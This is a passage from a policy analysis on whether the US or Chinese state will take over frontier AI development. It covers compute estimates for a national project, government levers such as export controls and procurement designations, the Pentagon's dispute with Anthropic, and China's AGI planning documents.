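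1. **Spending.** Apollo-era NASA took about 0.8% of GDP at its peak, equivalent to $244 billion in 2025. Berg and Ho assume that the project spends this much in each of three years, with 80% going on hardware.
2. **Chip performance.** Researchers count AI chips in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia model. In 2025 each dollar spent on H100s bought about 2.2×10¹⁰ FLOP per second, and Berg and Ho assume that this figure improves by 30% a year. The training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and uses 40% of the chips' theoretical speed. Doing the arithmetic at lower precision doubles the output.
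3. **Chip supply.** To check that the project could actually get the chips, they projected Nvidia's sales. American AI hardware was already worth about $99 billion, and they expected companies to add about $230 billion a year. This would come to 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, if one project had all of them.
4. **Power.** Those chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, compared with an average of 5.7 for New York City. Very large power plants usually take about five years to build. But companies were already planning to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project first in line.

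The first two inputs give the following sum:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2×10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP

Spending at the Manhattan Project's 0.4% of GDP would halve the result. The projection from Nvidia's sales is higher, at about 3×10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho settled on 2×10²⁹ FLOP, around 500 times the largest training run known at the time, and concluded that a project could bring compute growth forward by about two years. Pooling would account for about one of those years, because its four- to fivefold gain roughly matched a year's growth in frontier training runs.

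They also give two reasons the estimate may be too optimistic. A war over Taiwan might persuade the government to start a project but also cut off its chip supply. Developers also prepare for a very large training run with a series of smaller ones, which take time no matter how many chips are available.

### What the private build-out has left of the gain

Private companies have since supplied most of what extra state spending would have bought. Investment in AI data centres, chips and networking reached about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026). This matches the share of GDP that Berg and Ho took from the Apollo programme.

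Private companies also appear to be ahead of the national project's schedule in acquiring chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The world total tripled in 2025, and if it has kept growing at that pace, the five companies passed Berg and Ho's 27 million in the second half of 2026, more than a year early. Some of those chips are outside the United States, but probably too few to change this conclusion.

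OpenAI's plans are an even clearer sign. According to Epoch AI, the company expects its data centres to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. That is more than the 7.4 gigawatts Berg and Ho allotted to the whole project, although OpenAI's capacity would be spread over many sites. The company's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Two more years at that rate would give it about 28 million H100-equivalents, as many as Berg and Ho expected the entire country to have.

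More federal money would also run into shortages that money cannot quickly fix. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies two main limits on AI chip production in 2025: advanced packaging, which joins a chip's parts together, and high-bandwidth memory. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) described high-bandwidth memory as "becoming a binding constraint". Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, dominate its production. Part of any new American appropriation would push up their prices, and priority orders under American law probably have limited force in Korean factories.

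The gain from pooling has survived much better. Epoch AI gives these median estimates of the compute that each developer used in December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Compute |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 |
| All five | 6.13 |

A project that combined all five would have 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so a 3.5-fold increase equals about nine months of growth. If the government also took every chip that the five cloud companies own, the project would have about eight times OpenAI's compute, or about 16 months of growth, but this would shut down cloud services that much of the economy uses. The estimates for individual developers are uncertain, especially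 for Google DeepMind, whose true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Even so, nine to 16 months is a reasonable range for the project's remaining advantage, and nearly all of it comes from pooling compute.

Pooling compute could give a project less of an advantage over the leading company later in the five-year period. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the rest of the industry. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* includes an illustration in which the top two developers' joint share of world compute rises from 20% to about 80% within five years. If each then had 40%, even a project that took every AI chip in the world would have only 2.5 times as much compute as either of them. However, growth would probably have slowed by then, so catching up with a given advantage would take longer than it does now.

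It is also unclear how much a far larger training run would achieve. The largest run Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4's, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, one four-hundredth of Berg and Ho's figure. On their assumptions, OpenAI had enough chips at the end of 2025 for a run more than 20 times larger than Grok 4's, but companies have used their chips for other things, including experiments and serving customers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any other model at the time but did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy." A state project that pooled the companies' chips but drove away their researchers could easily waste a nine-month advantage.

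### What a state could add besides money

A government could still contribute pooled chips, permits, power and secrecy, but it can provide most of these without running a project. Trump offered to use emergency declarations to speed up Stargate's energy supply while leaving the venture privately run. Buchanan and Collins argue in *The AI Grand Bargain* that further progress depends on energy, foreign talent and protection from espionage, which only the government can provide or facilitate. They propose that companies and the state support each other more closely, which is compatible with private companies keeping the lead.

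Secrecy is a better argument for state control, for the reasons Aschenbrenner gives, but a state project could hide only part of its work. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permit records to track 86 data-centre sites, which have an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. A government might keep a project's algorithms and weights secret, but China would probably notice a new site that drew several gigawatts.

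Pooling chips is harder without the government, because competing companies have little reason to hand theirs to a rival and antitrust law might stop them if they tried. A government could order them to pool their chips or exempt them from antitrust law. If officials came to believe that nine to 16 months could decide a race with China, they would have a reason to start a project no matter how much private companies were spending. Officials who only want American AI to advance quickly can help with permits, power and security, and leave the companies in charge.

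## The case that the state will take control without a project

Washington has many options between helping AI companies and taking them over. On a third view, officials will use these options one at a time as their security worries grow, until the government controls whatever it cares about at the frontier developers without owning them. Supporters of this view, who set it out in 2024 partly as a reply to Aschenbrenner, call the process soft nationalization. They accept much of his argument, agreeing that private American companies are likely to build the most powerful systems, that these systems will affect the military balance, and that Washington will not willingly give up its lead.

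They disagree with him about what officials will do next. Merging the laboratories would end the competition that helped put American AI ahead. It would also be hard, since Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta are each worth more than $1 trillion and have tied their AI teams closely to the rest of the business. Most importantly, officials can usually get what they want without taking over a company, which they would do only as a last resort. They can impose security rules to prevent theft, for example, or restrict sales to foreign customers.

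Supporters of this view offer two scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts. In the first, set in 2029, American intelligence learns that China is developing swarms of AI-controlled drones. Washington makes AI companies work on military AI, requires security clearances for key researchers, puts its own representatives on company boards and demands permits for advanced chips. In the second, set in 2035, a biotech start-up's AI makes it easy to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups. The government buys the company, keeps the technology for itself and bans similar research elsewhere. The second scenario suggests that gradual control could still end in a takeover.

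The theory is a little too easy to confirm, because almost any government action can count in its favour. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) lists equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls and security vetoes, and concludes that the nationalization of AI "has already begun". But many industries sell to the government and obey its rules without being called nationalized. A more informative test is control, meaning whether officials can start or stop a training run after each step, and whether they have the resulting model.

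### What each lever can compel

1. Procurement terms let the government refuse to buy a model unless the developer accepts its conditions. Officials can also exclude a supplier as a security risk and make other contractors remove its products from their government work. This can be very expensive for a developer, but one that can live without the business can still say no.
2. The Defense Production Act goes further, because wilfully refusing a priority order under Title I is a crime, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Another part of the act lets officials demand information. President Joe Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.
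3. Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company gives certain technology to foreigners. They apply inside the United States too, since giving the technology to a foreign employee counts as a "deemed export". Officials can use this power by letter, within a day. It covers who receives a model, so it cannot make a company build one.
4. Security clearances give officials a say over staff. A developer that takes classified work has to assign people whom the government approves, and these are nearly always American citizens, while many leading AI researchers are not. By refusing a clearance, officials can keep a researcher off the classified work but not out of the company. Vetting a developer's entire research staff would probably take its consent or a new law.
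5. Equity stakes bring as much control as the votes attached to them. A small non-voting stake brings in money and little else. A "golden share" lets the government veto particular decisions, and a majority lets it replace the management. Washington owned about 60% of General Motors after the carmaker's bankruptcy in 2009, though it left daily decisions to the company.
6. Limits on release would require a developer to get approval before it deployed a model, roughly as a drug company does before it sells a drug. No general federal law imposes this on AI. Even a strict version would leave a company free to train a system and use it internally, which is a serious gap if the system's main value is that it speeds up AI research.

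Most of these powers only let officials exclude, delay or forbid. Officials would need a priority order or a controlling stake to make a company produce something.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most serious confrontation so far began over the terms of Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers, but it still prohibited them from using Claude, its family of models, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept that language, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

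Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its limits. He called the threats contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

Hegseth did not go through with the order. Instead, on 27 February and 3 March, he and Trump designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these actions and calls the government's record justifying them "slim". The Pentagon also gave its staff up to 180 days to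 remove Anthropic's products.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin sided with the company in March and again in August. She found that the designation she was reviewing violated the statute and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Her permanent injunction is still in force.

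The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled more favorably for the government. In April it declined to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The judges said Anthropic faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", and they did not want to manage military procurement during a war, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one.

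The courts reached opposite results largely because the statutes are worded differently. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, concerns the risk that "any person" will do so. The Washington majority therefore did not require the government to show malice. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority cited an agency whose researchers could not get Claude to answer some of their questions, and Anthropic's objection that an operation under consideration would breach its terms. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 act did require malicious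 intent.

The case is still open. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear it, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Rehearings are rare, but since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, therefore expects it to rehear this case.

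If the ruling survives, officials will be able to put strong pressure on any American supplier whose restrictions get in their way. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refused to send employees into a war zone without enough protection would now count as a supply-chain risk. An AI developer with large defence contracts would have to think hard before refusing a term that the Pentagon wanted.

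The Pentagon still failed to get what it had asked for. Anthropic kept its models and continued to decide what to train and when. After the designation, the government continued to use ClaudeGov, a version already running in its systems, but it could not make Anthropic train one without the disputed limits. Hegseth had sought freer use of Claude but ended up ordering its removal, an outcome close to the opposite of a government-run project.

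### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The government's second intervention was quicker and more effective. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter that barred all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic turned both models off for all customers that night and left its other models running, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

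Officials had therefore ordered a partial ban. Anthropic complied by cutting off all users, presumably because it could not reliably sort them by nationality in a few hours. Commerce could have foreseen this, but nothing in the public record shows that it intended a complete shutdown.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. Anthropic described the problem as narrow. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

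On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and to cooperate more with the government, MeriTalk reports. Access began to return on 1 July.

This is good evidence for soft nationalization. Officials used one letter to take a leading developer's best models off the market worldwide, without a vote in Congress or a purchase. They then used the restriction to obtain promises that no statute seems to have required. A company that saw this would probably consult the Commerce Department before its next major release, even if no law required it to.

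The order gave officials much less power over development. Anthropic could still train new models, although its foreign employees' loss of access probably disrupted work on these two. Commerce had no authority to direct a training run, and the directive did not give the government a copy of either model. If Fable 5 had been able to automate AI research, Anthropic's American staff could in principle have kept using it for that while the public had no access.

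### Shares in the companies

Unlike an order, equity gives the government a permanent interest in a company. In August 2025, the US government obtained about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded to the company. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board in most matters. The stake gives officials no say over frontier models, because Intel doesn't train any, but it did show that the administration was willing to own part of a strategic technology company.

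OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, which Kalash says would let citizens benefit from AI's growth. The company has also proposed a public wealth fund for the same purpose. They had not made a deal by July 2026, when Kalash was writing. Even with a deal, a 5% stake would not let the government start or stop OpenAI's training runs or claim its models.

A small government stake might even protect a company from stronger control. Kalash argues that giving up a few percent could cost an AI company less than harsh regulation or an antitrust case, and that a government which owns shares may be less eager to investigate. The government would then be shareholder, customer and regulator at once. He proposes putting any stake in a separate public fund with capped or suspended voting rights, so that officials could not use it to influence what models tell people.

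If the government followed this advice, its stake would slightly discourage a state project, because seizing the company's best team would damage the company and reduce the value of the public's shares. By contrast, the administration used its golden share in US Steel to keep a plant open, and a similar veto over an AI developer could cover the release or even the training of a model. The reported terms for OpenAI do not include such a veto.

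### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After these disputes, the administration turned to a voluntary agreement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies cannot be taken to court for breaking it. They can still start or stop training as they choose, and they keep their models.

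The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. The renaming is branding, but Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that the order also tells officials to propose a federal definition of the term. A definition could be useful later, because a law that restricts the most powerful systems has to specify which ones it covers.

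On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders he named were Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

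The group's job is much smaller than its name suggests. ETV Bharat's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026) notes that Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, the military service he created in his first term. He announced a committee to coordinate federal agencies and talk to companies, consumers and religious organizations. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's proper role. Under its charter, it will also review how the government learns of breaches and hacks, and recommend better responses "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

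No public information indicates that the group has a laboratory, a supply of chips or authority over training. Its deadline, counted from the announcement, is 1 February 2027, one day after the Pentagon's committee on the future of AI must report to Congress. Officials will therefore have two new assessments of the government's role at almost the same time.

The Justice Department then announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. The unit will coordinate criminal and civil cases that involve AI, recommend enforcement priorities and serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* that development would "continue to be powered by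 American innovators". Prosecutors cannot tell a company what to build, though they can punish it for breaking the law and punish foreign agents who steal from it.

### What Washington cannot easily order

None of these actions made a company train a model, which is probably the hardest thing for the government to get from a developer by legal force.

Title I of the Defense Production Act is the obvious tool, and the IAPS workshop treated a system built under a Title I order as a government-led project. But Congress designed the act mainly to move military orders ahead of commercial ones. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a priority order for an item it does not supply. The Pentagon would have a fairly good case if it wanted faster access to a version of Claude that Anthropic already sells. If it demanded a new model trained without Anthropic's limits, the company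 could answer that it offers no such product. Government lawyers would reply that the product is Claude with a few changes. No court appears to have decided this question, and the dispute did not resolve it because Hegseth dropped the threat.

A developer might also argue that its choices about how a model responds are a form of speech. Lin's ruling helps that argument only a little, because she protected Anthropic's right to criticize the government in public, which is a separate issue from whether the government can dictate what goes into a model.

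Even a valid order would apply to the company and not to its researchers, who could resign because the Thirteenth Amendment prohibits involuntary servitude. Frontier training depends on a fairly small number of specialists, so a company could obey the order and still be unable to produce a good model. A government would therefore usually do better to pay a cooperative developer, if one were available, than to compel a reluctant one.

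The president also has limited legal authority to take the property outright. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. The Defense Production Act originally let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. A few narrower powers survive, including one in the military draft law that lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote it with factories and mines in mind, and a court might not accept that it covers a model's weights.

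The D.C. Circuit's September ruling doesn't remove this obstacle. The judges deferred heavily to Hegseth and excused his failure to follow the required procedures, partly because the war with Iran, which had begun within days of the dispute, made the matter urgent. But they were interpreting a statute that already let him exclude suppliers. A president who wanted to seize a laboratory would need an existing statute that allowed it, or a new one from Congress.

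He would also have to pay, because the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", normally market value, for private property that the government takes for public use. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can be property for this purpose, so a developer would have a strong claim for its weights and algorithms as well as its buildings and chips. If the government ran the business temporarily, it might still owe money for that period, as it did after taking over a laundry and some coal mines during the Second World War.

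If the government seized a company worth $1 trillion, compensating the owners would cost as much as running a national project for eight years at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. The government could pay less by taking only the AGI team's chips, algorithms and model, but no market exists for a frontier model's weights, so the two sides would probably argue for years over their value. That dispute need not delay the seizure, because when Congress has authorized a taking, owners usually have to sue for compensation afterwards.

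Restricting the companies costs the government much less than taking ownership of them. Courts rarely treat a limit on how a company may use or sell its product as a taking, especially if the limit is brief, so the government would probably have owed nothing for the 18 days when Fable 5 was unavailable. This gives the government a financial reason to keep regulating the companies rather than nationalize them, however worried officials become.

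### Instead of a project, or on the way to one

One reading of 2026 is that these steps are replacing a project. When officials worried about a dangerous release, they stopped it within hours. They also got promises of better safeguards at almost no public cost. If an export order can address fears of misuse and a security rule can address fears of theft, two of the problems Aschenbrenner thinks only a government project can solve become more manageable. The administration's statements fit this reading. Blanche wants private innovators to do the work, and Clayton's group must look for improvements within the government's existing powers.

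The disputes have also made a voluntary merger less likely, at least while this administration lasts. Aschenbrenner's joint venture would need the leading developers to cooperate closely with the Pentagon, which one of them is suing.

On the other reading, the same steps are preparation for a project. Officials are learning which powers work on an AI company and who should use them. They have won a ruling that lets them act against an American developer without proving malice. They may soon have a legal definition of the most powerful systems, and they have put the head of the intelligence services in charge of coordinating policy. If they decided in 2029 to launch a project, they would start with better information and more legal precedents than they had in 2024. Clayton's remark that "the risk of not being first is high" is also close to a justification for one.

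The preparation argument is weaker than it first appears, because nearly all of these steps would also make sense for a government that only wanted to regulate AI, which would still need definitions, prosecutors and a report on incidents. Steps that mainly make sense as preparation would include asking Congress for money to buy chips on a large scale, building a secure site for a training cluster, or demanding a copy of each new frontier model. The actions of 2026 included none of these. The Genesis Mission is buying computers, but for specialized scientific models.

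The replacement argument also has a weakness, because the levers have so far worked only when officials wanted to stop something. They failed in February, when the Pentagon wanted a model on terms that its developer would not accept. That failure was tolerable because other companies could supply the military. A similar failure would matter much more if every developer refused, or if they all slowed down together while China kept going. The government would then need someone to build the system, and export orders could not get it built. The easiest solution would be a contract with a willing company, which could meet the IAPS test.

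Until something like that happens, replacement is the better explanation of what Washington has done. If it is right, by the end of 2031 the government will have issued more orders, attached more conditions to contracts and perhaps taken a few public stakes, but the companies will still be in charge of training. Carlini's question would then resolve as no, because officials can tighten their control a great deal without committing $10 billion to a single programme. The IAPS test is easier to meet unintentionally, since after one scare Congress might authorise the government to halt training, and after another it might require companies to hand over copies.

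## Whether Beijing would run a single national project

China has few of the legal obstacles that would slow a US government takeover of AI developers. The Communist Party has committees inside many private companies, and no Chinese court is likely to overrule the national leadership on a question of security. In 2020, two days before shares in Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, were due to begin trading, regulators stopped the listing. If Xi Jinping wanted the leading AI developers to merge, he could probably make them do it, so the forecast depends on whether he would want to. So far he has put more effort into spreading AI through the economy than into consolidating work on AGI.

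### The argument that he would

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the strongest case for centralization. The Washington think tank calls AGI a "top-priority project" within a planning system that the party increasingly runs from the centre. It traces the effort from a 2018 Politburo session, where Xi treated frontier breakthroughs as a source of national power, through local AGI initiatives that began in 2020, to the State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025. Success would let China catch up with American companies and build party rule into the models it exports.

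Chinese leaders also have a method for such projects, which they call the whole-nation system. They choose a strategic target and assign ministries, laboratories and companies to reach it, as they did for the atomic bomb and China's first satellite. On a visit to a technology park outside Beijing in February 2026, Xi urged entrepreneurs and officials to make full use of the country's ability to concentrate resources on major projects, according to a *New York Times* report summarized by the Greek news site Enikos.

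The state has the money too. Economists cited in that report estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more in 2025. But the $184 billion averages less than $8 billion a year, spread over many companies. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, describes a newer $8.2 billion AI fund that also invests in a range of start-ups. Under Carlini's test, a judge would probably count such funds, like research grants, as support for an industry and not a single project.

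A few state institutes already work on AGI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), founded in 2020, has backing from the city government and the science ministry. Its head is Zhu Songchun, a former researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre that translates and studies Chinese technology policy, reports that BIGAI openly aims to build AGI and has chosen not to pursue it through very large language models. BIGAI is close to being a government AGI project, but it is far too small to be one on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

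The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan are working on another possible national project. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* describes a test there of "embodied" AI, in which systems learn by acting in a physical environment, with plans to extend it nationwide. If the central government paid for that expansion and ran it as one programme, it could become a national project, though it would not resemble anything OpenAI is building.

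### What the official texts contain

China's leaders set out their priorities in published plans, and three of these bear on AGI.

The State Council's 2017 plan for AI aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that parts of the plan support each side of today's dispute. One principle was to use the socialist system's advantage in concentrating forces on major undertakings. The next two were "Market-Dominant", with companies choosing the technical direction, and "Open-Source and Open". One research goal was to combine people and machines in systems whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", but the plan included no programme to build an artificial mind.

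Some readers still think the 2017 plan refers to AGI because it contains the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". DigiChina's translators rendered it as "common AI". A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* also favors the "general-purpose" reading, because the words imply broad usefulness, not superiority to people at every cognitive task.

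The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is about adopting AI. CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), an English translation, calls for the use of AI agents and the latest smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The text covers farming, elder care, city government and dozens of other uses but never mentions AGI. It makes the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, responsible for coordination, but tells regions and ministries to adapt the policy to local conditions. This weakens Jamestown's argument, which treats the policy as the latest step in a drive for AGI. Chinese technology journalists also took the policy as a plan for adoption. A Synced commentary, translated by ChinAI (2025), predicted that China would be "fully AI-ized" in ten years.

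The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, has China "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in EUCLERA's English translation. The research firm Trivium China, in *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The Chinese phrase is the same as in 2017, but the context makes it more plausible that it refers to AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the next sentence deals separately with general-purpose large models, which suggests that the planners meant something else by "general AI".

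Even on that reading, AGI is a minor part of the plan. It comes at the end of a sentence about multimodal systems, agents, robots and swarms, in a chapter on computing power, algorithms and data. None of the plan's 20 main indicators measures progress towards it. Trivium China thinks the word "exploring" may mean that Beijing isn't convinced that current methods lead to AGI, or that it doesn't want to tie national strategy to a contested idea.

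The plan's strongest language is about chips. Planners promised "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in six priorities, including integrated circuits, machine tools and basic software. The plan leaves AI out of the six and lists it in the next section, on strategic frontiers, alongside quantum technology, fusion and deep-sea exploration.

Under the plan, the government will also study the feasibility of "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters", and it intends to start some of its national science and technology major projects for 2035 ahead of time. A state AGI programme would probably begin as one of those projects and run on one of those clusters. For now, the plan calls for market-oriented construction of computing infrastructure and gives companies the principal role in decisions about innovation.

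### Many developers with different bets

The specialists who doubt that China is centralizing AGI argue that its leaders want other things from AI. *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, September 2025) reported that most influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and that the leadership had not made it a national target. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* reads the five-year plan mainly as a programme for spreading practical applications. China's population is shrinking and ageing, so a robot that can do a retired worker's job solves a problem officials already have. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reads the plan the same way in *China’s next five-year bet on AI* but warns that the government's enthusiasm doesn't guarantee success.

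Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". In her account, interest in AGI comes from scientists and companies, who present their research as a contribution to whatever the state has asked for. Some of this interest reaches the top leadership. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must perceive and act in the physical world, briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi. The briefing shows that leaders wanted to hear about the subject, but a budget would be stronger evidence that they intend to run a national project.

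Meanwhile the companies are competing with each other to build AGI. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that DeepSeek plans to at least double every department in pursuit of AGI, and that Zhipu (Z.ai) intends to put money from a domestic share listing toward its own attempt. NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push* reports that Yao, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said he wants to found a long-term AGI organization in China, at an event that local authorities co-hosted and senior Beijing officials attended. If officials were preparing to merge these efforts, they would have little reason to encourage another one.

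The developers also disagree about how to reach AGI. DeepSeek has bet on mathematics and coding, natural language, and multimodal systems. ByteDance and Tencent have invested more in world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action. Several leading scientists think AGI needs a robot body, while the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao expects large models to remain the foundation. A single project would have to choose among these approaches or run them all, and running them all would give up much of the benefit of merging.

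Provinces and cities add to the fragmentation. Shanghai, Shenzhen and other local governments have set up their own AI laboratories and pilot zones, RAND notes, and Beijing's city government gives companies free computing worth tens of millions of dollars. Local officials want successful companies in their own territory and would lose them to a national project based elsewhere. Central ministries are also asking for more than one model. A policy on AI in manufacturing, translated by CSET, calls for the deep application of "three to five" general-purpose models.

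Open releases of AI models fit poorly with a strategic weapons programme. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, for anyone to download. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), a feature in the state-run *Global Times*, praised it as a member of the "China team". A government that thought its best model would decide the balance of power would not welcome a release that made the model available to the US military.

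Open weights also remove one reason for a national project. When a Chinese developer publishes its weights, the state gets the model for free. It would need to take over development only if it wanted to decide what was built next or keep the result from others.

### How far the state controls each company

Beijing can get much of what it wants without merging its AI developers into a single project, because it has more power over them than Washington has over American developers. The evidence for this varies in quality.

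The most public arrangement is the "national team" of AI companies. In 2017 the science ministry gave Baidu responsibility for a national platform on self-driving cars, Alibaba one for managing cities, Tencent one for medical imaging and iFlytek one for speech. By 2019 the list had grown to 15 companies. The ministry was dividing the field among them, although the team is sometimes taken as evidence of a central project. It also chose the members before DeepSeek and Moonshot existed.

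The state also owns small stakes in some technology companies' subsidiaries. In 2021 a state-backed entity linked to the internet regulator bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got a board seat, and company records in 2023 showed a similar stake in an Alibaba unit. These "golden shares" give officials a direct say in the companies, but their known purpose is mostly to supervise online content. No public evidence shows that the state-appointed directors decide on training runs.

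Travel limits are a better sign that the government sees AI researchers as strategic assets, though much of the evidence comes from unnamed sources. Published exit rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 allow officials to bar people from leaving if they endanger industrial or technological security, according to the AFP report in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported in May that top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek already needed approval to travel. In September it reported that some executives' spouses and children now needed approval too, even for short trips. The industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

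Accounts differ on how these two sets of limits are connected. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), a report from Taiwan, treats the September rules as the legal basis for widening the controls, while Bloomberg describes the rules as a separate measure.

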